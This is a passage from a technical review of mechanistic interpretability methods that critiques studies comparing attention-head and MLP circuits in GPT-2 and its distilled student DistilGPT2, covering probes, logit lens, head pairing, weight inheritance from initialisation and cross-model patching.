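They also compared circuits for different tasks using the intersection over union, which is the number of shared parts divided by the number that appear in either circuit. They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Node overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness across tasks (0.86), mostly because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks. Overlap predicted faithfulness poorly in the middle of the range. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories, and no symmetric measure of overlap can predict both results because it gives the same value in either direction.

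High overlap can also result from components that almost every task uses. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks in five models, keeping the top 10% of components each time. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. With EAP-IG, these components made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the layers, the median was 78.4% and the difference in accuracy loss was 5.4 points.

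The shared parts were mostly MLPs, which made up more than 90% of EAP-IG's circuits in two Gemma 2 models. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks but less consistent across examples. The neurons common to at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit.

The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If researchers found the teacher's circuit with one method and the student's with the other, the difference between methods could easily hide any effect of distillation.

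The teacher's numeral circuits include nearly all of its MLPs, so finding MLPs in the student's circuit is weak evidence that the two models share a method. The heads are more informative, since the circuit for indirect object identification failed on numerals even with every MLP in place. A keep-only test leaves the shared MLPs working, so its result depends more on having the right heads than the result of a removal test like Li and Subramani's does.

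### How much one model's circuit varies

Before attributing a difference between two circuits to distillation, a researcher needs to know how much the circuit changes when the model stays the same. This calls for repeated searches in each model:

1. Draw several sets of prompts. The 1,536 numeral prompts are enough for 15 separate sets of 100.
2. Find a circuit in the teacher and in the student on each set, with the same method and replacement value for both. Vary the order in which the search tests components, and the random seed if the method has one.
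3. Compare the teacher's circuits with each other, the student's with each other, and the teacher's with the student's.

Let $d$ be a measure of the difference between two circuits, and write $\bar d_{TT}$, $\bar d_{SS}$ and $\bar d_{TS}$ for its average over the three kinds of pair. The difference beyond ordinary variation is then

$$\Delta = \bar d_{TS} - \frac{\bar d_{TT} + \bar d_{SS}}{2}$$

For example, if two searches in the teacher each return 14 heads and 11 are in both, their intersection over union is 11/17, or 0.65, so $d$ is 0.35 for that pair. If teacher and student circuits also differed by about 0.35 on average after the researcher had matched their heads, that difference would not be evidence that distillation had changed anything. Some properties, such as the number of heads, are easier to compare because they don't require matched heads.

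The cost is modest for models this small. Repeating Haskins and Adams's experiments 15 times would take less than a day.

A clearly positive $\Delta$ would show that the circuits differ, but the copying study gives reason not to conclude that their computations differ too. Within one model, the next step is to run each circuit on the other circuit's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did. Between two models, the researcher would have to keep only the student's counterparts of the teacher's heads and test whether they are enough for the task.

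Haskins and Adams do not appear to have measured this variation. Their threshold sweep comes closest, but it changes only one setting in one model. It is unclear whether any other distillation study has measured it. Bayat Makou and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of circuits across tasks, models and stages of training and found none that combined repeated searches with transfer tests and causal checks.

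Judging from published head counts, the variation could be large. At the same threshold, Lan and Barez's numeral circuit in GPT-2 has 14 heads, while the one in Haskins and Adams's sweep has 18 or 19. So if a student's circuit had four or five fewer heads than its teacher's, the difference would be no larger than the one between these two circuits from the same model.

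## Finding out what each component does

Researchers give components roles such as "numeral mover" by checking where a head attends, which tokens its output makes more likely, what information the activations contain, and whether changing one part of the head changes the answer. They need these checks because the arrow from T-L7-H11 to T-L9-H1 in the teacher's diagram doesn't show what either head does.

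### Where a head looks

Lan and colleagues drew each head's attention pattern as a heat map, averaged over many prompts. In both T-L1-H5 and T-L4-H4, each numeral attends to earlier numerals. To tell the two heads apart, Lan and colleagues wrote prompts with months in the right order and numerals in random order. In T-L1-H5, numerals still attended to numerals and months to months. In T-L4-H4, only months attended to months. T-L4-H4 therefore responds to the order of a sequence, while T-L1-H5 responds to members of the same type in any order.

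An attention pattern doesn't show what the head writes, and a head can attend heavily to a token without doing anything useful. The weights add up to one, so even an idle head must attend to something, often the first token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) cites a measurement in which almost 80% of attention in the largest Llama 3 model went to the first token. Very different patterns can also give the same result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which Jain and Wallace drastically changed a model's attention weights without changing its predictions.

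A head's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the value it copies, so comparing two attention heat maps can't establish which head contributes more. From the final token, T-L9-H1 gives the last numeral a weight of 0.55, and S-L4-H1 gives it 0.71. Haskins and Adams count the higher weight as a sign that the student relies more on its head, but the student's head could attend more and contribute less.

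### What a head writes

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, calculate what a head would write if it attended to a single token $t$:

$$\text{logits}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_{OV}$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Given "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. The successor score is the share of tokens on which the head passes, across eight kinds of sequence such as numbers, months and letters. A head that scores above one half is a successor head. Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

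Lan and colleagues changed the test for GPT-2. Their successor score is the percentage of cases in which the next numeral is among the head's top five tokens, out of the whole vocabulary. The copy score is the same percentage for the input numeral itself. Haskins and Adams report both scores for the two models:

| | T-L9-H1 | S-L4-H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor score | 87.37% | 96.64% |
| Copy score | 59.27% | 3.61% |
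| Average successor score, all heads in the model | 3.29% | 4.89% |

(The teacher's figures match those that Lan and colleagues had already published, so they are probably not a separate measurement.)

Both heads clearly promote the next numeral. The teacher's two scores add up to more than 100%, so in at least 46.64% of cases both numerals were in the top five. The student's head almost never puts the numeral it was given in the top five, which makes it look more specialised. But the logit difference depends on which numeral ranks higher and by how much, and a top-five score doesn't record either.

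An output score also misses what a head supplies to later components. Given a month, T-L9-H1 doesn't favour the next month. For "August", its top tokens include "eighth" and "ninth". Yet this head is necessary for the model to continue lists of months, so a later component probably turns the ordinal into a month.

Independent evidence supports calling T-L9-H1 a successor head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the attention outputs of GPT-2 small into simpler features, and found features in layer 9 that favour the next item in sequences of numbers, dates and letters. These features depend heavily on T-L9-H1. However, the top ten features were all related for only 14 of the model's 144 heads, which suggests that over 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. The successor head that Gould and colleagues studied in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms.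 On ordinary text, continuing sequences accounted for only 38.2% of its benefit to the model's predictions. "Successor head" therefore describes what T-L9-H1 and S-L4-H1 do on sequences, and the two may differ on other text.

### What the activations contain

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt, such as its last numeral, from the model's activations $h$:

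$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The researcher trains only $W$ and $b$, leaving the model unchanged. Haskins and Adams trained a probe at each layer on 80% of their examples and tested it on the rest. If a probe does much better than chance, the information is present in a form that a linear map can extract, though the model may not use it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well on networks trained on both tenses. Much of the information came from the word embeddings the networks started with. With random starting embeddings, the probe's accuracy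 fell to 60–63%.

Information can also remain in a transformer's residual stream after the model has used it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with activation patching in an image transformer trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the positions of the objects with over 90% accuracy, but patching those positions didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly at the same positions, but patching them could change the answer from 1 to 2, so a researcher relying on the probe would have chosen the wrong layers.

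A probe is more convincing when an intervention backs it up. Gould and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-1.4B to predict the last digit of numerals. It also worked on 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, giving 2 for "February", for example. They found similar directions with a second method and used those to edit the input to the successor head. When they subtracted the direction for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Edits that raised the last digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits that lowered it mostly failed because the head is biased towards larger numbers.

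### Patching half of a head

Activation patching can be restricted to one half of a head. Let $A_{ij}$ and $v_j$ be the head's attention weights and values on the clean prompt, and $A'_{ij}$ and $v'_j$ those on the corrupted one. In the corrupted run, the researcher replaces the head's output with one of these:

$$\text{QK patch: } W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v'_j \qquad\qquad \text{OV patch: } W_O \sum_j A'_{ij}\, v_j$$

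The QK patch restores the head's attention pattern, and the OV patch restores the information the head reads from the positions it attends to. For a head that always attends to the latest numerals, the QK patch should have little effect, because the numerals are in the same positions in both prompts. The OV patch gives it the right numerals to copy. For a head like T-L4-H4, whose attention depends on the order of the numerals, the QK patch can matter too.

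The effects of the QK and OV patches don't have to add up to the effect of patching the whole head. Suppose a head's attention weight on the last numeral is 0.9 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run. With an attention weight of 1, the value there would add 2 to the logit difference in the clean run and nothing in the corrupted run. The head's clean contribution is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The QK patch restores 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the OV patch restores 0.5 × 2 = 1. The remaining 0.8 comes back only if the researcher patches both.

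### The numeral circuit, role by role

*Numeral detection (T-L4-H4 and S-L2-H4).* In both heads, numerals attend to earlier numerals. When Haskins and Adams restored the attention output of each head's layer at the numerals, the logit difference rose by 0.411 in the teacher and 0.491 in the student. Using QK patching, they traced most of the effect to these two heads and T-L4-H10, which is probably a backup. They conclude that the layer is "solely responsible and sufficient" for encoding the sequence. This claim is too strong because the gains are small compared with the intact models' logit differences of 6.11 and 3.75.

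The paper's probes for individual numerals reach about 73% at layer 5 of the teacher and 95% at layer 3 of the student, and both reach 100% one layer later. The paper attributes these jumps to the detection heads. But the probes read the residual stream after each layer's attention and before its MLP, so anything T-L4-H4 writes is already there at layer 4. MLP 4 or a head in layer 5 could explain the teacher's jump at layer 5 at least as well.

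*Numeral mover (T-L7-H11 and S-L3-H11).* These heads bring information about the numerals to the final token, and the OV patch gives good evidence for it. Patching T-L7-H11 raised the score by 0.164, which was 8.3 times as much as the next-best head in its layer. S-L3-H11 raised it by 0.344, or 6.36 times the next best. The comparison covers only heads in the same layer, though, and the probes suggest that T-L7-H11 has help. Accuracy in reading the full sequence from the final token was:

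| | Two layers before the mover | One layer before | The mover's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 7.6% (layer 5) | 41.4% (layer 6) | 70.1% (layer 7) |
| Student | not given | 4.7% (layer 2) | 59.9% (layer 3) |

More than half of the teacher's rise comes before T-L7-H11 writes anything. The three layer 6 heads in the teacher's numeral circuit may do some of the moving. In the student, almost all of the rise comes in one step.

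*Successor head and MLP (T-L9-H1 and MLP 9, S-L4-H1 and MLP 4).* The output scores are the main evidence for the two heads. Haskins and Adams also trained probes to predict the next numeral. Their accuracy was 29.4% at layer 7, 75.3% at layer 8 and 94.3% at layer 9 in the teacher, and peaked at 77.6% at layer 4 in the student. These probes can't show that the model has computed the next numeral. In an ordered sequence the last numeral determines the next one, so a probe can learn to output 5 whenever it detects a 4.

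The logit lens avoids this problem. It applies the model's own unembedding to the residual stream after each layer and needs no training. Lan and colleagues found that on 1,531 of 1,536 numeral prompts, the last numeral was the top token at some point in layers 6 to 8, and the next numeral was the top token from layer 9 onwards. For example, when the last numeral in a prompt was 5, the top token was 5 after layer 8 and 6 after layer 9. The probe's 75.3% at layer 8 therefore probably reflects the last numeral.

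After layer 9 the probe's accuracy falls again, even though the lens still gives the right answer. If the probe read the final position, it missed information that the unembedding, itself a linear map, could extract. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent.

Lan and colleagues attribute finding the next numeral mostly to MLP 9, and suggest that T-L9-H1 may only boost the answer or act as a backup. The lens can't separate the two, because both write to the stream between layer 8 and layer 9. Removing MLP 9 from the intact model does far more damage than removing the head, which supports giving MLP 9 the larger role. For number words, later layers also contribute. Given "six seven eight nine", the top token is "10" after layer 9 and becomes "ten" only after layer 11.

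In the student, the correct numeral appears at layer 4, and Haskins and Adams think that MLP 4 calculates it from the numeral that S-L4-H1 supplies. But that head has a successor score of 96.64% and a copy score of 3.61%, so it seems to supply the next numeral already. Applying the lens between the layer's attention and its MLP would help show which of them computes the next numeral.

### The changing label of T-L1-H5

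Lan and colleagues named T-L1-H5 a "similar member" detector because of its attention pattern. In Haskins and Adams's heat map, repeated words such as "in" also attend to their earlier occurrences, so they tested whether the head mainly tracks repetition. A probe for whether a token had appeared before reached 56.5% in layer 1, compared with 82.2% in layer 7. A probe for the previous numeral reached 18.18% on T-L1-H5's values, compared with 5.19% in layer 0 and 6.49% in layer 2. Haskins and Adams concluded that the head mainly encodes the previous numeral, but kept the old name to avoid confusion.

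An accuracy of 18.18% is weak support for the new label, since guessing among the ten or so possible numerals would give about 10%. The same probe reached 15.58% in the teacher's layer 11 and 16.88% in the student's layer 4. The test set probably had 77 cases, because all five percentages for this probe are multiples of 1/77, and 77 is about a fifth of 384, the number of numeral prompts in some of the other experiments. That would mean 14 correct answers for T-L1-H5, 12 for the teacher's layer 11 and 13 for the student's layer 4.

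The probe may also have been in the wrong place. A head computes its value vector at each position before it moves any information. If T-L1-H5 copies the "2" to the position of the "3", the "2" will appear in the head's output at that position, but not in its value vector there. A probe on the output would be a fairer test.

OV patching supports the new label better. Restoring T-L1-H5's OV circuit raised the score 2.84 times as much as restoring that of the next-best head in its layer. The clean and corrupted prompts repeat the same words but differ in their numerals, so the repeated words can't explain the effect. The attention pattern shows that the head gets the numerals from earlier positions. "Previous sequence member" would be an even better name, since the head treats months the same way.

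The label given to T-L1-H5 affects the comparison with the student. Haskins and Adams found no student head with the same attention pattern and concluded that distillation had removed T-L1-H5's function. If that function is to record the previous numeral, student head S-L2-H4 may perform it too, because numerals in that head also attend to the numerals before them.

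## Pairing teacher components with student components

A researcher has to decide which student component corresponds to which teacher component before saying that the student kept, merged or lost part of the teacher's circuit. Haskins and Adams, for example, pair T-L9-H1 with S-L4-H1. Both are head 1 of their layer, but in two independently trained models the shared number would not be evidence that the heads correspond. A layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so swapping heads 1 and 7, along with their weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

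### What "the same head" could mean

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

- *Function.* They do the same job, wherever they are.
- *Position.* They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth. T-L9-H1 is about 82% of the way from the teacher's first layer to its last, and S-L4-H1 is 80% of the way through the student's, so these two match in relative depth only.
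- *Development.* They appear at the same point in training.
- *Relation.* They exchange information with corresponding components. If T-L7-H11 feeds T-L9-H1, then T-L7-H11's counterpart should feed S-L4-H1.
- *Configuration.* Their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott tested position and development on heads that attend to the previous token. The models were Pythia networks of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random seeds. A head's score on a sentence of $n$ tokens is its average attention from each token to the one before:

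$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across every model and seed. The layer in which the heads appeared was much less consistent, even between seeds of the same size. So retraining a network can move a head's behaviour to another layer, and a pairing rule that fixes the layer in advance can miss a real counterpart. (Trott measured where the heads attend, which isn't enough to establish that they do the same job.)

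### Matching by role or by attention pattern

For their main comparison, Haskins and Adams worked out each head's role and paired heads with the same role. This is the most direct way to compare functions, but the result depends on how they describe each role, as it did for T-L1-H5. A researcher may also find a match too easily by choosing the best-looking of 72 student heads.

Correlating attention patterns makes pairing components depend less on judgement. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on the greater-than and indirect object identification tasks. They shortlisted the 20 student components that contributed most directly to the output, looked for matches on 500 prompts and checked them on another 500. On greater-than, the attention patterns of teacher head T-L9-H1 and student head S-L4-H1 had an average correlation of 0.945.

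That figure covers the whole attention pattern, most of which has little to do with the task. The weight that matters is the one from the final token to the last two digits of the starting year. For the year 1804, the two heads gave those digits almost identical weights, 0.870 and 0.871, but for 1505 the teacher's head gave them 0.085 and the student's 0.233. Two heads that both place most of their attention on the first token will also correlate highly, even if they distribute the rest differently. On indirect object identification, the same method gave correlations of up to 0.78 for student heads that did not perform the same function as the teacher heads.

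Attention patterns also leave out what a head writes. But their big advantage is that each entry refers to a pair of token positions, which are the same in both models.

### Why cosines need shared coordinates

Haskins and Adams use a different rule when they pair components automatically for their alignment score. For attention heads, they average each head's activations over all prompts, keeping the token positions separate, and take the cosine similarity of the two averages:

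$$S(c_T, c_S) = \cos\big(\text{vec}(\bar a_{c_T}),\ \text{vec}(\bar a_{c_S})\big)$$

Here $\bar a$ is a table with one row per token position, and "vec" lays its rows end to end as a single vector.

A cosine compares the first number in one vector with the first number in the other, the second with the second, and so on. This makes sense only if coordinate 1 means the same thing in both models. Suppose someone took GPT-2 and rotated its residual stream by a matrix $R$, changing the weights to compensate:

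$$W_O \to R\,W_O, \qquad W_Q \to W_Q R^\top, \qquad W_K \to W_K R^\top, \qquad W_V \to W_V R^\top$$

Suppose a model's residual stream is rotated by a matrix $R$, with matching changes to the attention heads, embeddings, MLPs and unembedding. Every query, key, value and logit would stay the same, but each head's output $o$ would become $R\,o$. GPT-2 rescales individual coordinates before each head reads the stream, so not every rotation works exactly, but any reordering of the coordinates does. With 768 coordinates and a random rotation, the cosine between $o$ and $R\,o$ would usually be within 0.1 of zero, even though the original and rotated models would compute the same thing.

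Activations inside a head can vary even more without changing the head's output. For example, reversing the sign of both the value matrix and the output matrix leaves that output unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the old and new value vectors is −1.

GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 appear to share a coordinate system, probably because the student started with some of the teacher's weights. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured an average cosine of 0.977 between the two residual streams at corresponding layers, which would be very unlikely in two models trained independently. The training loss may also have directly favored keeping the same coordinates. Hugging Face's training code can add a term that rewards cosine similarity between the two models' final hidden states, and the example command for DistilBERT uses it.

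Even with shared coordinates, the mean activation may be the wrong thing to compare. Mean ablation works because a component's average over many prompts carries almost no information about any one of them. The cosine of two means therefore mostly compares the parts of the activations that don't depend on the prompt. Suppose a teacher head writes $c + s\,u$, where $c$ is a constant vector, $u$ is a direction, and $s$ varies with the prompt and averages zero. A student head that writes $c - s\,u$ has the same mean, so the cosine is 1, even though the student head pushes the answer the opposite way on every prompt. Subtracting each head's mean and comparing how the two heads vary over the same prompts would detect this difference.

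### Leading eigenvectors for MLPs

The rule for MLPs does subtract the mean. Haskins and Adams collect an MLP's activations over all tokens and prompts, centre them and find the three directions along which they vary most. These are the leading eigenvectors $u[1]$, $u[2]$ and $u[3]$ of the covariance matrix. The similarity of two MLPs is then

$$S(c_T, c_S) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big|\cos(u_{c_T}[k],\ u_{c_S}[k])\big|$$

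The scores are absolute values because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. Unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.03 on average, so the scores above 0.6 that Haskins and Adams highlight are far above chance.

The formula compares the first direction only with the first, the second only with the second, and so on, which can make similar MLPs look different. Suppose both models' MLPs vary along the same three directions, with variances of 5, 4 and 3 in the teacher and 4, 5 and 3 in the student. The first two eigenvectors change places. Their cosines are both 0, the third is 1, and the similarity is 0.33 for two MLPs that use exactly the same directions. Let $U_T$ and $U_S$ have the three eigenvectors as columns. Comparing the two sets as a whole avoids the problem:

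$$S' = \frac{1}{3}\,\big\lVert U_T^\top U_S \big\rVert_F^2$$

This sums the squared cosines of all nine pairs of directions. It gives 1 in the example.

### Nearest neighbour or one-to-one

To turn similarity scores into pairs, Haskins and Adams match each teacher component with its nearest neighbour in the student, the most similar component of the same type. Several teacher heads can have the same partner, and some sharing is unavoidable because the teacher has twice as many heads as the student.

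This rule can represent a merger but not a loss, because it gives every teacher head a partner, however poor the match. Even T-L1-H5 gets one, although Haskins and Adams found no counterpart for it by hand. The rule also doesn't have to use every student head, so the comparison may leave out a head that does something new in the student.

The alternative is to allow each student head only one partner and choose the pairs with the highest total similarity. Take two heads in each model, with these similarities:

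| | Student head 1 | Student head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher head A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Teacher head B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with student head 1, so the student appears to have merged them. One-to-one assignment pairs A with student head 2 and B with student head 1, for a total similarity of 1.65, so the student appears to have kept both heads. Both rules use the same similarities, so the choice of rule can decide whether a study reports compression. With real models, one-to-one assignment would also leave 72 teacher heads unpaired, whether or not the student had merged their functions into other heads.

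A sensible compromise is to accept a pair only if each head is the other's nearest neighbour and the two are more similar than unrelated heads are, and to examine the rest individually. Neither rule keeps the layers in order, so a teacher head in layer 9 could be paired with a student head in layer 0. Trott's relational criterion would help catch such cases.

### Which layers to compare

Researchers can also pair whole layers before looking at individual heads. Faumi and Sumanathilaka tried two schemes. Same-index mapping pairs layers with the same number, such as layer 5 in both networks. Proportional mapping pairs layers at the same relative depth, so the student's last layer is matched with the teacher's last.

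They scored each pair of layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't need shared coordinates. They ran 1,000 short stories through both models and averaged each story's activations over its tokens. Let $X$ hold the teacher's averages, with one row per story, and $Y$ the student's. The matrix $XX^\top$ then contains the similarity of every story to every other story in the teacher, and $YY^\top$ the same for the student. CKA measures how well these two tables of similarities agree:

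$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(XX^\top,\, YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(XX^\top,\, XX^\top)\ \text{HSIC}(YY^\top,\, YY^\top)}}$$

HSIC (the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) is a measure of how strongly the entries of the two tables vary together. Rotating the teacher's activations has no effect, because $XR(XR)^\top = XX^\top$. The results were:

| | Same-index | Proportional |
|---|---|---|
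| CKA, early layers | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| CKA, middle layers | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| CKA, late layers | 0.314 | 0.790 |
| Average cosine of attention patterns | 0.631 | 0.894 |

Same-index mapping would suggest that the student's late layers have little in common with the teacher's. But layer 5 is the student's last layer, so its output must be ready for the unembedding, while the teacher has six more layers after its own layer 5. Proportional mapping is the better choice. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude from the contrast that the student compresses the teacher's computation into fewer steps rather than leaving out its later steps.

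The paper is inconsistent about which layers it compared. Its formula is $g = \lfloor d \cdot 11/5 \rfloor$, where $d$ is the student's layer and $g$ the teacher's. This pairs student layers 3 and 4 with teacher layers 6 and 8, as in the logit lens results. But the paper's description of the mapping lists teacher layers 7 and 9, which the formula would give with ordinary rounding. The one-layer difference matters because the student was probably made from teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, which are the layers that rounding gives.

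### Heads the student started with

Hugging Face's distillation code, *Distil*, includes a script that initialises the student before training, labelled for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. It copies teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 into student layers 0 to 5, along with the embeddings, the final normalisation and the unembedding. The instructions call a good initialisation "crucial". The released model could in principle have been initialised from different layers, because the script is not a record of how Hugging Face trained it.

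If it is right, S-L4-H1 started as an exact copy of T-L9-H1, which explains why they share a head number. We can test this against the published pairs in the table. Ranawat's *How Does Model Distillation Impact Circuits?* is the source for the two pronoun heads, and the other pairs come from Haskins and Adams. The last column gives the teacher head that the script would have copied into the student head's place.

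| Job | Teacher head | Student head | Student head started as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeral detection | T-L4-H4 | S-L2-H4 | T-L4-H4 |
| Numeral mover | T-L7-H11 | S-L3-H11 | T-L7-H11 |
| Successor | T-L9-H1 | S-L4-H1 | T-L9-H1 |
| Previous token | T-L4-H11 | S-L2-H11 | T-L4-H11 |
| Pronoun choice | T-L11-H8 | S-L5-H8 | T-L11-H8 |
| Pronoun choice | T-L10-H9 | S-L5-H1 | T-L11-H1 |
| Duplicate token | T-L0-H1 | S-L0-H5 | T-L0-H5 |
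| Name mover | T-L9-H9 | S-L5-H2 | T-L11-H2 |
| Induction | T-L5-H5 | S-L3-H10 | T-L7-H10 |

Five of the nine pairs share a head number, and in all five the layers also fit the script. If head numbers were arbitrary, each pair would have a 1 in 12 chance of matching, and the chance of five or more matches would be about 1 in 2,600. This is strong evidence that the student inherited these heads. Distillation may have preserved or adjusted them, but it didn't have to rebuild them from the teacher's outputs.

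At least two of the pairs with different numbers probably aren't counterexamples to inheritance. Haskins and Adams chose one representative teacher head for each job in indirect object identification, though the teacher has several. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list T-L7-H10 among the teacher's induction heads and T-L11-H2 among its name movers. So S-L3-H10 and S-L5-H2 also started as heads of the right kind, but not the ones Haskins and Adams chose. Examining what T-L0-H5 and T-L11-H1 do in the teacher would show whether inheritance also explains the remaining two pairs, the duplicate-token pair and one pronoun pair.

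Inheritance also offers a simpler explanation for the missing counterpart of T-L1-H5. The student's script skips layer 1, so the student never received a copy of the head. Haskins and Adams suggest instead that the student dropped the head's function because it wasn't crucial. BERT, a model whose heads can attend in both directions, has a similar head in layer 1, and they couldn't find its counterpart in DistilBERT either. They take this as a sign that students of different architectures may tend to discard the same functions. But DistilBERT's script also skips layer 1, so the head's absence from both students is weak evidence of which functions distillation discards.

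Haskins and Adams also matched two heads in BERT with two in DistilBERT, but neither student head started as a copy of its partner. For example, BERT's numeral detector is head 2 of layer 4, while DistilBERT's is head 9 of layer 1, which started as a copy of head 9 of BERT's layer 2. Its function may have come from that head or developed during training. The BERT models do the numeral task poorly and their heads have less distinct roles, so these pairs are weaker evidence than those from GPT-2.

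### The student's L1-H5 on greater-than

The greater-than task gives the result that is hardest to explain by copying. Faumi and Sumanathilaka treat T-L1-H5 as one of the heads that encode the starting year. They assumed that its counterpart was the student's head with the same layer and number, and they patched both heads. Restoring the clean activation recovered 0.557 of the lost performance in the teacher and 0.465 in the student. They conclude that the student preserves this stage of the computation.

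According to the script, however, S-L1-H5 started as a copy of T-L2-H5, not T-L1-H5. T-L2-H5 may also carry the year, or training may have rebuilt the function in a head that happens to have the same number. It may also be that patching almost any early head helps, because many of them pass on some information about the digits at that position.

The third explanation seems the most likely. Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched only two heads in the student, both chosen by their numbers in the teacher, so there is no unrelated head for comparison. The teacher's two scores also add up to 1.16, more than the entire effect, so the two patches must overlap in what they restore. Patching all 12 heads in the student's layer 1 would quickly show whether head 5 is special.

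### What distillation changed

A student head that starts as a copy of a teacher head can change during training. Gould and colleagues' successor score depends only on the embeddings, MLP 0, the head's value and output matrices, and the unembedding. The script copies all of these, so S-L4-H1 would begin with exactly the same score as T-L9-H1. The published scores use a slightly different method, but they suggest that the student's head became better at promoting the next numeral and almost stopped promoting the current one. This difference may be a real effect of training the copied head.

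The student's MLP 4 started as a copy of the teacher's MLP 9, but Haskins and Adams found it slightly more similar to the teacher's MLP 10 (0.687) than to MLP 9 (0.634). MLP 10 was not copied, so MLP 4 may have had to take over some of its function. The gap is small, though, and training with a different seed could reverse it.

The natural baseline for such comparisons is the student before any training. Anyone can build it with the script and measure the same attention patterns, successor scores and similarities. Whatever it already has comes from copying, and only the differences from it can come from training. Several other controls would separate inheritance from rebuilding:

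1. *Compare the weights.* For each head in the released student, calculate the similarity of its weight matrices to those of all 144 teacher heads. An inherited head should be closest to the one it started as, even if its behaviour has changed.
2. *Start from random weights.* Distil several students that share nothing with the teacher at the start. If numeral movers and successor heads still appear, with no tendency to share the teacher's head numbers, then training can create them without copying. Activation cosines wouldn't work here, so the researcher would have to pair heads by role or attention pattern.
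3. *Train without the teacher.* Start from the copied layers but train only on predicting the next token. If the circuit comes out the same, the teacher's soft targets had little to do with it.
4. *Copy other layers.* If a student that starts with teacher layer 1 keeps T-L1-H5's function, the released student probably lacks it because of the choice of layers.

*How to Distill your BERT* (2023) shows that the fourth control is practical, although the paper measured performance, not circuits. It compared BERT students that started from different teacher layers, with four runs for each choice. With ordinary distillation, starting from lower layers significantly improved results on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The choice of layers therefore has effects that survive training. A comparison based on one released student can't separate these effects from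 those of distillation.

### Patching between models

Similarity between two components is only correlational evidence that they do the same job. A causal test is to replace a component's activation with its partner's from the other model and measure whether the model receiving it still works. If S-L4-H1 does the job of T-L9-H1, its output should be a usable replacement.

Prakash and colleagues used this kind of patching between Llama-7B and fine-tuned versions of it, on their task of tracking objects in boxes. Copying activations from a fine-tuned model into the matching heads of Llama-7B raised its accuracy, which helped locate the improvement in particular groups of heads. Pairing the heads was easy because fine-tuning starts from the original weights. Each head's counterpart has the same layer and number, and the two models have nearly the same coordinates.

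Ranawat swapped components between GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on a task in which the model has to choose the right pronoun. Replacing the student's components with the teacher's raised the average logit difference by 68% but reduced accuracy by 7.7%. Replacing the teacher's components with the student's caused no significant loss. Ranawat concludes that distillation largely preserved the circuit.

The first result is possible because the average logit difference can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model has logit differences of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 on four prompts, and a swap changes them to 2, 2, 2 and −0.6. The average rises by 69%, from 0.8 to 1.35, but accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Larger outputs from the teacher's heads could cause this, because they would strengthen each head's effect whether it pushes towards the right answer or the wrong one. So the 68% increase doesn't show that the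 teacher's heads work well in the student.

The second result could have an even simpler cause. GPT-2 has backup components, so replacing one of its heads may do little damage whatever the replacement is. On numerals, even a student head that wrote nothing useful could replace T-L9-H1 with little loss in performance.

To allow for this, a researcher can compare the swap with an ablation of the same head:

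$$\text{transfer} = \frac{F(\text{swapped}) - F(\text{ablated})}{F(\text{intact}) - F(\text{ablated})}$$

A score of 1 means the other model's head works as well as the original, and 0 means it works no better than a mean activation. For T-L9-H1 on numerals, the denominator is only about 0.54 units of logit difference, so a reliable score would require many prompts. Ablating the known backups first would increase the denominator. The researcher should also swap in other student heads from the same layer, because if S-L4-H7 worked as well as S-L4-H1, the test would not support the pairing.

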